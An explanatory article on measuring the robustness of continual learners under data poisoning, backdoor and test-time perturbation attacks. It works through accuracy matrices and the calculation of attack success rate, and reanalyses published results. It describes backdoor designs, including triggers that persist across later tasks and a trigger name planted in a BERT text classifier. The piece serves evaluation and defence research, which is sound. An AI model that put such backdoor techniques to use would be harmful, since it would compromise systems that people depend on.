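# Measuring the robustness of continual learners under attack

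## What does it mean to attack a model that learns one task after another?

A continual learner is a machine-learning model trained on one task after another, usually with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Developers use continual learning when new data keep arriving and retraining from scratch would take too much computation, or when privacy rules stop them from keeping old data. It also gives attackers openings that ordinary training does not. Someone who supplies the data for a single task can tamper with it, and training on later tasks may then undo the damage or spread it to tasks whose data were never altered. Measuring a continual learner's robustness therefore means measuring how much accuracy it keeps under attack, on which tasks, and at what point in its training.

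Researchers often test continual learners on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which they split into five tasks of two classes each. In the usual class order, the model first learns to tell aeroplanes from cars, then birds from cats, deer from dogs, frogs from horses and finally ships from lorries. While it trains on deer and dogs, it no longer sees aeroplanes, cars, birds or cats. This sequence is the running example below.

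### Forgetting, and the methods that limit it

By the time an ordinary neural network has learned to tell ships from lorries, it has lost most of what it learned about aeroplanes and cars. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because all the tasks share the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an adjustment that helps the new task usually moves them away from values that worked for the old ones. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not, even after little training on the new data. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

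*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) groups methods for reducing forgetting into three families: regularization, replay and parameter isolation. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) uses the same three families and adds one for hybrids.

Regularization methods add a penalty to the loss, the error score that training tries to make small. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

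loss = loss on the current task + ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the previous task, and Fᵢ estimates how much a small change in that parameter would affect performance on the old tasks. In practice, another constant scales the whole penalty. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the model's outputs on the new task's images. Neither method needs stored images from old tasks.

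Replay methods keep some old examples, or train a second model to generate substitutes, and mix them into the training on each new task. Parameter isolation gives each task its own parameters, either by adding new ones or by freezing part of the network once a task is finished. In the extreme case, every task has a separate network, so nothing is forgotten and poisoned data in one task cannot harm another. But parameter isolation usually requires knowing, at test time, which task an input belongs to.

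Two settings differ in whether the model is told which task an input belongs to. In task-incremental learning, the model is given a photograph of a dog and the label "task 3", so it only has to choose between deer and dog, and a random guess is right half the time. In class-incremental learning, it gets no task label. After the fifth task it must choose among all ten classes, and a random guess is right one time in ten. It must also separate classes that it never saw together, such as dogs and cats, and it tends to favour the classes it learned most recently.

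The same method can work well in one setting and fail in another. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) tested EWC on handwritten digits split into five pairs. It scored 99.06% in the task-incremental setting but 20.64% in the class-incremental one, where a network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.89%. A model that classified only the last pair of digits correctly would score about 20%. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting, because a method in the class-incremental setting may have had very little accuracy to lose before the attack.

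### The accuracy matrix

Evaluators test the model after every stage of training to track its accuracy on each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) arranged these results as a matrix in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, and most later work has kept some form of it. The entry a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task k, so each row shows the accuracy on every task at one point in training, and each column shows how the accuracy on one task changes over time. The values below are made up for illustration and describe a learner with three tasks and no attacker.

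| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy is the mean of a row, over the tasks learned so far:

A(k) = (1/k) Σⱼ a(k, j), for j = 1 to k

After task 3 it is (0.62 + 0.78 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.78. After task 2 it was 0.88.

Forgetting looks down a column. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined it as the fall from the best accuracy that the model ever had on a task to the accuracy it has now:

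f(k, j) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), taking the maximum over all earlier stages l < k

Task 1 peaked at 0.86 and ended at 0.62, so its forgetting is 0.24. Task 2 fell from 0.90 to 0.78, a forgetting of 0.12. The mean forgetting over these two earlier tasks is 0.18. The last task is left out because the model has not trained on any later task that could overwrite it.

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the present accuracy with the accuracy just after the model learned the task:

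BWT(k) = (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ [a(k, j) − a(j, j)], for j = 1 to k − 1

For task 1 this is 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18, for task 2 it is 0.78 − 0.90 = −0.12, and the mean is −0.15. A negative value means that later training reduced performance on earlier tasks.

The two measures differ here (0.18 against 0.15) because training on task 2 improved accuracy on task 1 before task 3 reduced it, and backward transfer doesn't include a peak in between. Chaudhry and colleagues used a similar case to argue for their definition. If accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages, forgetting is 0.3, while the other calculation gives a loss of only 0.2. One measure can even show a loss while the other shows a gain. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on six text tasks in turn and reported a forgetting of 1.50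 points and a backward transfer of +0.38 for their full method. On average, the model's final scores on the earlier tasks were slightly higher than just after it learned them, but still below their best.

Average accuracy alone does not show whether a model has forgotten old tasks or failed to learn new ones. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two models with the same average: one scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second because it has forgotten everything, and the other scores 100% and 0% because it has learned nothing new. An attacker could push a learner towards either extreme, and the average would fall by the same amount.

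Forgetting measures how far a model falls from its best result on a task, so it stays low on a task that the model never learned properly. This limitation matters more under attack, because an attack that prevents learning can lower the forgetting score. Chaudhry and colleagues paired forgetting with intransigence, which measures something that forgetting alone does not, the gap on a new task between a model trained on all the data together and the continual learner.

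### Backdoors, poisoning and test-time perturbations

Attacks on a continual learner differ in when the attacker acts and in what the attacker wants.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to part of the training data so that the model learns to associate it with a label the attacker chose. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to an input, and the model gives that label. The model classifies inputs without the trigger normally, so clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, may stay high throughout. Evaluators therefore need a separate measure, the attack success rate, for inputs that carry the trigger. Continual learning complicates the attack because the model keeps training after the attacker plants the backdoor and before they use it.

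In poisoning without a trigger, the attacker acts only during training. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on particular inputs. The damage appears on ordinary test data, so the accuracy matrix can record it directly. In a task sequence, the poisoned task, whose training the attacker alters, can differ from the target task, on which the attacker wants the model to fail. For example, an attacker might tamper with the frog and horse images in task 4 to make the model forget the aeroplanes and cars from task 1.

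In a test-time perturbation attack, the attacker takes a finished model and looks for a small change to an input that causes an error, without poisoning a task or otherwise interfering with training. For a language model, Liu and colleagues define this search as finding the change Δ to a text's numerical encoding that makes the loss largest, where the size of Δ must stay within a budget ε. They approximate the answer in a few steps, each of which moves the encoding in the direction that raises the loss fastest and then pulls it back inside the budget if it has moved too far. With photographs, the same search runs over pixel values. Accuracy on inputs altered this way is called robust accuracy, and it depends on ε, so a figure reported without its budget means little. Later training can still change the result because it changes the model being attacked.

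### Poisoned task, tested task, time of testing

Attacking a continual learner differs from attacking an ordinary model because damage to one task can spread to others. Pawlak and colleagues compared the same poisoning under ordinary and continual training. They blurred every training image of one of the two classes in task 3 of the CIFAR-10 sequence and left the labels correct. When a network trained on all ten classes together, final accuracy on the task 3 classes fell by 47.4 points, while accuracy on the other eight classes rose slightly. When a network learned the tasks one after another in the class-incremental setting, using LwF to limit forgetting, accuracy fell in every part of the sequence. The test images were unaltered, and the figures are averages over five runs.

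| Tested on | Tested after | Clean run (%) | Poisoned run (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 (poisoned) | Task 3 | 67.2 | 45.8 | 21.4 |
| Task 3 (poisoned) | Task 5 | 50.2 | 41.9 | 8.3 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | Task 5 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 18.5 |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | Task 5 | 63.9 | 50.2 | 13.7 |
| All five tasks | Task 5 | 60.5 | 46.0 | 14.5 |

Someone summarizing these results could report any of the five losses as "the accuracy drop under attack", but the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest. The attack, the method and the dataset are the same in every row, and only the tested task and the time of testing differ.

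In the first two rows, the accuracy lost to poisoning on task 3 shrinks from 21.4 to 8.3 points because the clean model forgot more than the poisoned model did. The clean model lost 17.0 points on task 3 in that period, while the poisoned model lost only 3.9, falling from 45.8% to 41.9%. Because of the blind spot described above, an evaluator who looked only at forgetting on task 3 would conclude that poisoning had made the learner more stable.

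The choice of tested task can also change which attack looks more damaging. Pawlak and colleagues tried a variant that blurred both classes of task 3 instead of one. At the end of training, it lowered the score on task 3 by 10.3 points, more than the one-class version did. Across all five tasks, it lowered the score by only 2.7 points, less than a fifth of the drop from the one-class version.

The result of an attack on a continual learner thus depends on at least three things: which task was poisoned, which task was tested, and when the test took place. When Pawlak and colleagues moved the one-class blur from task to task along the CIFAR-10 sequence, poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to later training. They add that a defender usually has most control over the first task, so this worst case may be the easiest to prevent. With five tasks, there are 55 ways to choose a poisoned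 task, a test at or after that point, and a tested task among those already learned. A single percentage is either one of these 55 results or an average over several of them. According to Pawlak and colleagues, most work on poisoning continual learners reports accuracy right after the poisoned task, which leaves out how the remaining tasks change the damage.

The same positions apply to attack success rate and to recovery, which is the part of the lost accuracy that a defence restores. Test-time perturbations do not poison a task, so only the other two positions apply to them.

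The method and the setting have to be considered alongside these positions, because they determine whether damage can spread between tasks at all. When a replay buffer of 2,000 stored images replaced LwF, the one-class blur still lowered accuracy by 7.8 points across the five CIFAR-10 tasks, but final accuracy on the four unpoisoned tasks stayed within about half a point of the clean run. That experiment favored the defender, because every image stored before task 3 was guaranteed to be clean, a guarantee that Pawlak and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

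## How are clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and attack success rate calculated?

Once an attacker has planted a backdoor, the value of each entry in the accuracy matrix depends on which test inputs the evaluator uses. Unaltered inputs give clean accuracy. Inputs with the trigger give triggered accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). A mixture of both kinds of input gives attacked accuracy, which can take almost any value between clean and triggered accuracy.

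### Three outcomes for a triggered input

Clean accuracy is the ordinary matrix entry, measured on the attacked model:

clean accuracy(k, j) = unaltered test inputs of task j that the model classifies correctly / all unaltered test inputs of task j

As before, k is the last task the model has trained on and j is the task under test. For the next two measures, the evaluator takes the test inputs of task j that do not belong to the attacker's chosen class, adds the trigger to each of them and counts the labels that come out:

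triggered accuracy(k, j) = triggered inputs that receive their true label / all triggered inputs

ASR(k, j) = triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label / all triggered inputs

A triggered input can also receive a label that is neither the true one nor the attacker's. These other errors make up the remainder, so

triggered accuracy + ASR + other errors = 1

A low ASR therefore does not mean that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. In a made-up example, an attacker wants the model to label every photograph with the trigger as an aeroplane, and the evaluator tests 1,000 triggered photographs of cars. The model labels 50 of them as aeroplanes, 300 as cars and 650 as ships or lorries. The ASR is only 5%, but the model has misclassified 70% of the photographs.

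Continual learners are prone to this because forgetting produces many errors unrelated to the trigger. Lin, Ye and colleagues (*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, 2026) trained a defended learner on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and poisoned 5% of the training data in every task. When they removed the component that gives each task its own small network, the ASR was only 0.10%, but clean accuracy was 34.98%. They do not report triggered accuracy, but a model that gets about two thirds of clean images wrong is unlikely to do much better on triggered ones.

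The number of other wrong labels a model can choose depends on the setting. In a two-class task where the model is told the task, there is no third label, so ASR is 1 minus triggered accuracy. In the class-incremental setting, every new task adds more wrong labels. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoors in ordinary models, uses the gap between 1 and the sum of ASR and triggered accuracy to judge how well a defence restores correct labels. Across its four datasets, the gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with 10 to Tiny ImageNet with 200.

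Papers use different names for triggered accuracy. Wu and colleagues call it "robust accuracy", a term that elsewhere refers to accuracy under test-time perturbations. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses "poisoned accuracy", and *BDFirewall* (2025) uses "poisoned sample accuracy".

Clean accuracy cannot replace any of these measures. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), an attacker poisons the replay buffer of a model that classifies network traffic as harmful or benign. Overall accuracy was 0.9992 with 1% of the buffer poisoned and 0.9776 with 10%. But at most poisoning levels, the model classified harmful traffic with the trigger as benign essentially every time.

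ASR also needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor sometimes predicts the attacker's label by mistake. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same triggered inputs through the backdoored model and a matching clean one, and takes the difference in ASR as the effect of the backdoor. This comparison is especially useful for class-incremental learners, which tend to favour recently learned classes. If the attacker's class is recent, a clean model may already assign it to many inputs from old tasks, and without a baseline, those errors would count as successful attacks.

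Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, call a backdoor persistent only if its ASR stays high after each later task.

### Leaving out the attacker's own class

The formulas exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a correct answer on one of them looks the same as a successful attack. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, defines ASR only over test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label.

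Including them can produce a high ASR with no attack at all. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, according to *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020), so task 1 of the running example has 1,000 aeroplanes and 1,000 cars. Suppose the attacker's label is "aeroplane" and the evaluator adds the trigger to all 2,000 images. A perfect model that nobody has attacked labels the 1,000 aeroplanes as aeroplanes, and the evaluator reports an ASR of 50%. More generally,

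reported ASR = q × r + (1 − q) × ASR

where q is the share of triggered inputs that belong to the attacker's class and r is the share of those that the model labels correctly. For the perfect, unattacked model, r is 1 and the true ASR is 0, so the reported figure equals q. That is 50% in a balanced two-class task and 10% in a balanced ten-class one.

In a task sequence, the mistake affects only some tasks. With "aeroplane" as the attacker's label throughout, the perfect model would have an ASR of 50% on task 1 and 0% on the other four tasks, which contain no aeroplanes. An evaluator could easily misread this as a backdoor that works only on the oldest task.

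Published definitions of ASR are sometimes ambiguous. Lin and colleagues divide the number of poisoned test images misclassified as the attacker's class by the number of all poisoned test images in the task, then average over tasks. They do not say whether the total includes images that truly belong to the attacker's class. For their full defence on split CIFAR-10, they report an ASR of 0.37% and a clean accuracy of 99.10%, which suggests that correct answers on those images do not count as successes. If they did, the average ASR would probably be around 10% or higher. But if the total still includes those images, ASR cannot reach 100% on a task that contains the attacker's class, even when the attack always works.

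### Mixing clean and triggered inputs

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) presented their experiments as the first to defeat continual learners with backdoors. They trained a small network with EWC, a regularization method, and gave it each image's task identity at test time.

The experiments use two sequences of five tasks built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits. Task 1 uses the original images, and each later task rearranges the pixels in its own fixed random order. In split MNIST, each task contains two digits. Task 1 is to tell 0 from 1, task 2 is to tell 2 from 3, and so on.

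The attacker wanted the model to fail on task 1 but left the training data of task 1 alone. Instead, the attacker put a small grey square in the lower right corner of 1% of the training images in one or more later tasks and gave those images a false label. In permuted MNIST, the false label was always 0. In split MNIST, it was the first digit of the pair, so a 3 with the square became a "2". Umer and colleagues compared three attacks:

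- The sustained attack poisoned tasks 2 to 5.
- The short-term attack poisoned tasks 4 and 5.
- The acute attack poisoned task 5 only.

After training on all five tasks, they tested task 1 with the square on 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its test images. They tested the other four tasks on clean images only. The table gives accuracy on task 1. The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from the 0% and 50% scores using the formula below.

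| Sequence | Attack | 0% triggered | 10% | 25% | 50% | Implied triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | Sustained | 0.9797 | 0.9196 | 0.8332 | 0.6864 | 0.39 |
| Permuted | Short-term | 0.9804 | 0.9649 | 0.9429 | 0.9043 | 0.83 |
| Permuted | Acute | 0.9805 | 0.9670 | 0.9479 | 0.9136 | 0.85 |
| Split | Sustained | 0.9858 | 0.9466 | 0.8799 | 0.7608 | 0.54 |
| Split | Short-term | 0.9825 | 0.9452 | 0.8785 | 0.7598 | 0.54 |
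| Split | Acute | 0.9636 | 0.9281 | 0.8638 | 0.7513 | 0.54 |

Only the test set changes from left to right along a row. If m is the share of test inputs with the trigger, then

attacked accuracy = (1 − m) × clean accuracy + m × triggered accuracy

and therefore

triggered accuracy = [attacked accuracy − (1 − m) × clean accuracy] / m

This assumes that the images with the trigger are about as hard to classify as the rest. For the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, the 50% column gives (0.6864 − 0.5 × 0.9797) / 0.5 = 0.393, the 25% column gives 0.394 and the 10% column gives 0.379. All three scores therefore describe one model with a triggered accuracy of about 0.39, even though they look like mild, moderate and severe damage. The implied value is less consistent on split MNIST, where it falls from about 0.6 in the 10% column to 0.54 in the 50% column. The fall is much the same for all three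 attacks, which suggests that the choice of test images causes it.

Umer and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control the amount of forgetting, but their test varies m, the share of test images that carry the trigger. The same model would have scored about 0.95 with the trigger on 5% of the images and about 0.39 with it on all of them. The attack caused no forgetting of task 1 as measured with the accuracy matrix, since clean accuracy was 0.9797, slightly above the 0.9779 of a model trained without any attack. The losses of "nearly 8%" and "nearly 7%" that they report for the short-term and acute attacks on permuted MNIST also depend on m. These figures are from the 50% column, and with the trigger on every image the losses would be about 15 and 13 points.

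The 2020 paper reports no ASR, but its accuracy figures give an upper limit on it. Accuracy on triggered images was 0.39, so ASR was at most 0.61, and less if some of the errors were not the one the attacker wanted. This limit also depends on whether the triggered test images included the attacker's target class, 0, which Umer and colleagues do not say. If they did, and the model still classified the 0s correctly, accuracy on the other nine digits was about 0.33 and the limit rises to 0.67.

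On split MNIST, the missing detail matters much more. *Learn2Mix* (2024) reports that 0s make up 9.87% of the MNIST training images and 1s make up 11.24%, so 0s are about 47% of task 1. Suppose the trigger pushes images towards the first digit of the pair, as the attacker intended. If only 1s carried it, a triggered accuracy of 0.54 means that 46% of them were misclassified. If both digits carried it, most of the correct answers were for 0s, and about 87% of the 1s were misclassified.

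### How averaging over tasks shrinks the loss

Under the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, average accuracy over the five tasks fell from 0.9652 with no triggers in the test data to 0.9065 with triggers on half of the task 1 images. Accuracy on task 1 fell by 0.2933 and the other four scores did not change, so the average fell by one fifth of that, or 0.0587. Because only half of the task 1 images had triggers, the task 1 loss is itself half the loss on triggered images, and the average shows only a tenth of it.

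When an attack damages one task out of T, average accuracy falls by that task's drop in accuracy divided by T. Even a fall from 100% to zero on the target task would lower the average by only 20 points over five tasks, 5 points over the 20 tasks Lin and colleagues use for Tiny ImageNet, and less than 3 points over the 35 tasks in one of Li and colleagues' sequences.

Umer and colleagues also stress that the attack left the other tasks unharmed, which would make it harder to detect. This is nearly true on clean images, where accuracy on task 5 was 0.9481 after the sustained attack and 0.9626 without one. But they never put the trigger on test images from tasks 2 to 5, where the network had learned it. The attack may well work on those tasks too, perhaps better than on task 1, and an average that included triggered images from every task could be far lower than 0.9065.

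### Was the acute attack on split MNIST more severe?

Poisoning more tasks did more harm on permuted MNIST, but on split MNIST Umer and colleagues called the acute attack "slightly more severe", although it poisoned only one task. They doubted that the difference was statistical noise. They suggested that the sustained attack might have weakened the trigger's link to each false label by pairing it with four different ones, whereas the acute attack used only one.

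Their reading is based on the final scores, of which the acute attack's 0.7513 is the lowest. But the three models had different clean accuracies to start with. Measured from each model's own score on unaltered task 1 images, the acute attack caused the smallest loss at 50% triggered, 0.212, compared with 0.223 for the short-term attack and 0.225 for the sustained one. The implied accuracy on triggered images is almost identical, at 0.539 for the acute attack, 0.537 for the short-term one and 0.536 for the sustained one.

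The acute attack's final score is lower because clean accuracy was 0.9636 after it, compared with 0.9858 after the sustained attack. If the poisoning caused that difference, the acute attack did do slightly more total harm, but through errors on images without the trigger. The proposed explanation concerns the strength of the trigger and would not account for those errors. The difference could also be due to chance. Clean accuracy was below the unattacked model's 0.9811 after the acute attack but above it after the sustained one, and Umer and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

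### An attacked accuracy of 45%

The same difficulty arises in a follow-up, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022). They still targeted task 1, but replaced the grey square with an image border too faint for people to see and poisoned only the last of five tasks, again at 1%.

On split MNIST, the attacks targeted two versions of generative replay, in which a second model produces substitutes for old training images. DGR gives each substitute its most likely label, and DGR-D gives it the predicted probabilities for all labels. Every task used the same two labels, 0 and 1, and the model was not told which task an image came from. To attack either version, the attacker can take images from task 1, add the trigger, falsely label them 0, and hide them in the training data of the last task.

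Accuracy on task 1 fell from 0.96 to 0.46 with DGR and from 0.98 to 0.45 with DGR-D. Umer and Polikar summarize this as a fall from 96% to 45%, taking one figure from each method, and call the result "essentially random guess" for a two-class problem.

The test design suggests a different reading, because the task 1 test set contained clean images of 0 and triggered images of 1. If the model gets every clean 0 right and every triggered 1 wrong, its accuracy equals the share of 0s in the test set. That share is about 47% if the test set has roughly the same balance as the training set, so a nearly perfect attack would produce scores like the 45% and 46% reported. If the model still classified at least 90% of the clean 0s correctly, it got at most about 7% of the triggered 1s right. There are only two labels, so every misclassified 1 receives the attacker's label, and the ASR is 93% or more.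 A model that guessed at random would also get half of the clean 0s wrong, even though those images carry no trigger.

Umer and Polikar's class-incremental run on the same digits supports this reading. In that run the model chose among ten labels, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Under attack, accuracy on task 1 was 43% with DGR and 44% with DGR-D, far above chance and again close to the share of 0s.

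The resemblance to guessing comes from the test design. If there are N balanced classes and the evaluator adds the trigger to every class except the attacker's target, a fully successful attack leaves an accuracy of 1/N, which is also the expected accuracy of random guessing. Correcting the score for chance therefore cannot separate the two cases. Umer and Polikar correctly interpreted a similar result in another experiment, which used ten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. EWC's accuracy on task 1 fell from 0.88 to 0.10, and they took this to mean that the trigger had caused the model to classify the other nine digits as the attacker's label.

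They calculated ASR directly for two harder datasets, split CIFAR-10 and split SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Method | Task 1 accuracy, no attack | Task 1 accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split SVHN | DGR | 0.63 | 0.14 | 98% |
| Split SVHN | DGR-D | 0.55 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | DGR | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | DGR-D | 0.80 | 0.34 | 100% |

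The attack succeeded almost every time in all four cases, yet attacked accuracy ranges from 0.14 to 0.40. Most of that variation comes from the clean part of the test set. In CIFAR-10, half of the task 1 test images are clean aeroplanes and half are triggered cars, nearly all of which are misclassified. DGR's attacked accuracy of 0.40 therefore implies that it classified about 79% of the clean aeroplanes correctly, while DGR-D's 0.34 implies about 68%. Ranking the two methods by attacked accuracy would put DGR six points ahead, although they differ by only one point on the triggered images.

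## Does a backdoor planted at one task still work after later tasks?

Umer and Polikar measured success rates of 98% to 100%, but they poisoned the last task, so no further training could weaken the backdoor before they tested it. If an attacker instead poisons the aeroplanes and cars in task 1 of the CIFAR-10 sequence, the model still has to train on four more tasks. Those tasks contain no triggers, and training on them can erase the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, just as it erases what the model learned about aeroplanes. An ASR measured right after task 1 therefore shows only that the attacker planted the backdoor.

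Methods that limit forgetting can help a backdoor survive, because the backdoor is one of the things the model has learned. Li and colleagues saw backdoors both fade and survive in models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Eight existing backdoors faded over a sequence of 35 tasks. Li and colleagues also designed a backdoor whose effect on the parameters resembled that of ordinary training. It survived, and they argue that the protection against forgetting helped to preserve it.

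### ASR as a series

To follow a backdoor over time, an evaluator keeps the tested task j fixed and calculates ASR(k, j) after every stage k, from the poisoned task p to the last task T. Retention compares the two ends of this series:

retention = ASR(T, j) / ASR(p, j)

If the model learns task j only after the poisoned task, the series starts at ASR(j, j) instead. Li and colleagues' test of persistence requires that ASR never fall more than a fixed amount below its value just after poisoning, and that clean accuracy stay close to that of an unpoisoned model. This test measures the fall in ASR as a difference rather than a ratio, and the two measures can disagree about weak backdoors. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% is only 10 points, but it halves the ASR.

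The two backdoors below are made up. Both were planted at task 1, and the evaluator tests them on task 1 throughout.

| Backdoor | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 | After task 5 | Average | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Steady | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The two backdoors have the same average attack success rate (ASR), but after the last task one works less than half the time, while the other works as well as it ever did.

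### Three backdoors that fade and one that lasts

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing backdoors at task 1 of split CIFAR-10 and trained the model on the remaining tasks with LwF. They report that all three failed after two or three further tasks. Heat maps of an example image showed the model's attention moving from the trigger to the object in the photograph.

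Yet the average ASRs of the three attacks under LwF were 75%, 74% and 73%, which is high for attacks that failed. The averages include the early stages, when the attacks still worked, so they can be high even if the backdoor later fades, as in the table above. The heat maps also follow one image rather than the whole test set.

Guo and colleagues then designed a "latent" backdoor for an attacker who controls the training of a single task. Broadly, it ties the trigger to parameters that later training tends not to change. They tested it on all 36 combinations of six learning algorithms, three datasets and two network architectures. ASR was at least 90% in 26 of them and never below 82.02%. The backdoor also lasted when they planted it at later tasks. Lin and colleagues have since used it as one of the attacks for testing their defence.

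The results table gives one ASR per combination rather than a series. The value for LwF on split CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 matches a figure that Guo and colleagues elsewhere call an average, so the other values are probably averages too. If so, readers can't calculate retention from the table.

In one of their text experiments, they trained BERT, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks, and made a baseball player's name the trigger for labelling hockey posts as baseball. ASR averaged 93.4% and was lowest after the final task, at 85%. Since the initial ASR cannot have exceeded 100%, retention was at least 0.85.

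### What the attack costs in clean accuracy

A high ASR does not show whether the model still works on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues use separate tables to report clean accuracy with and without the latent backdoor. The rows below combine some of their results for the smaller network, a five-layer convolutional network (CNN). The six algorithms include XdG, which switches on different parts of the network for each task, and A-GEM, a replay method.

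| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | EWC | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Split MNIST | XdG | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Permuted MNIST | DGR | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | A-GEM | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

On split MNIST, the attack works about equally well against EWC and XdG, but it lowers EWC's clean accuracy by 9 points and XdG's by only 3. A developer who knows that EWC normally makes almost no mistakes on these digits might well investigate a model that gets 9% of them wrong. These accuracies are averages over five tasks, so EWC's loss could come entirely from a 45-point drop on one task, which would leave the model close to guessing between that task's two digits.

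The loss of clean accuracy depends on the attack as well as the learner. Guo and colleagues also tested a "blind" backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with the training code used for every task. Against EWC on split MNIST, again with the CNN, it reached an ASR of 0.97 and left clean accuracy at 0.98. This backdoor is stronger and reduces clean accuracy less, but the attacker has to interfere throughout training.

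The paper's summary understates how much the latent backdoor reduces clean accuracy in one case. It reports that clean accuracy rose by 0.6% on average for the two replay methods with the CNN, but the averages calculated from the paper's tables fall by 4.3 points, from 0.762 to 0.718.

Before any attack, DGR classified only 22% of the permuted MNIST digits correctly, where random guessing would get about 10%. Few people would trust or use such a model, so an attacker would gain little from a backdoor in it. The ASR of 0.91 also needs a baseline, because some of the model's many errors would match the attacker's label even without the attack.

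How many would match depends on how the errors are distributed. At 22% accuracy, 78% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, an unattacked model gives the attacker's label to about 9% of inputs from other classes. With ten equally common digits, those inputs make up 90% of the total, so if every error is the attacker's label, the figure rises to 0.78 / 0.90, or about 87%. The backdoor could therefore account for nearly all of the reported ASR or for very little of it. Guo and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned model labels the triggered images, which would settle the question.

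### Averaging over a growing number of tasks

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) studies prompt-based continual learning, in which the model starts from a large pretrained image network and learns small sets of extra inputs, called prompts, that steer the network towards each new task. Such learners forget relatively little and store no old images. The paper considers an attacker who supplies the data for one class and adds a trigger to at most 25 images without changing their labels.

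The attack reached an ASR of up to 100% on a set of bird photographs divided into five tasks, with clean accuracy within half a percentage point of the unattacked learners'. It was sometimes less effective on longer sequences. Against a learner called CODA-Prompt, its ASR was 98.16%, 96.55% and 71.27% when 200 classes of images were divided into 5, 10 and 20 tasks, respectively. In the 20-task case, clean accuracy was almost the same with and without the attack.

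Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower ASR on long sequences to forgetting. That is plausible, but the number of classes per task also falls from 40 to 10 across the three sequences. The figures come from separate runs, so they do not show how one backdoor changed over time.

Their way of averaging also makes fading harder to detect. At each stage t, they average ASR over the data of all tasks learned so far:

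average ASR(t) = (1/t) Σⱼ ASR(t, j), for j = 1 to t

This assumes that each task contributes equally. Like average accuracy, average ASR can hide which task caused a change. In a made-up example, it falls from 1.00 after task 1 to 0.80 after task 2. If ASR is now 0.60 on task 1 and 1.00 on task 2, the backdoor has weakened on the old images. If the two values are swapped, the backdoor still works perfectly on the old images but less well on the new classes.

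### Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model

Nguyen and colleagues also found that a trigger can work without any backdoor. Their attacker searches for a faint pattern that pushes a substitute model towards the chosen class, rather than using a fixed square. The resulting pattern can fool models in general, including unpoisoned ones. Such a pattern is a test-time perturbation, and defences against perturbations may stop it.

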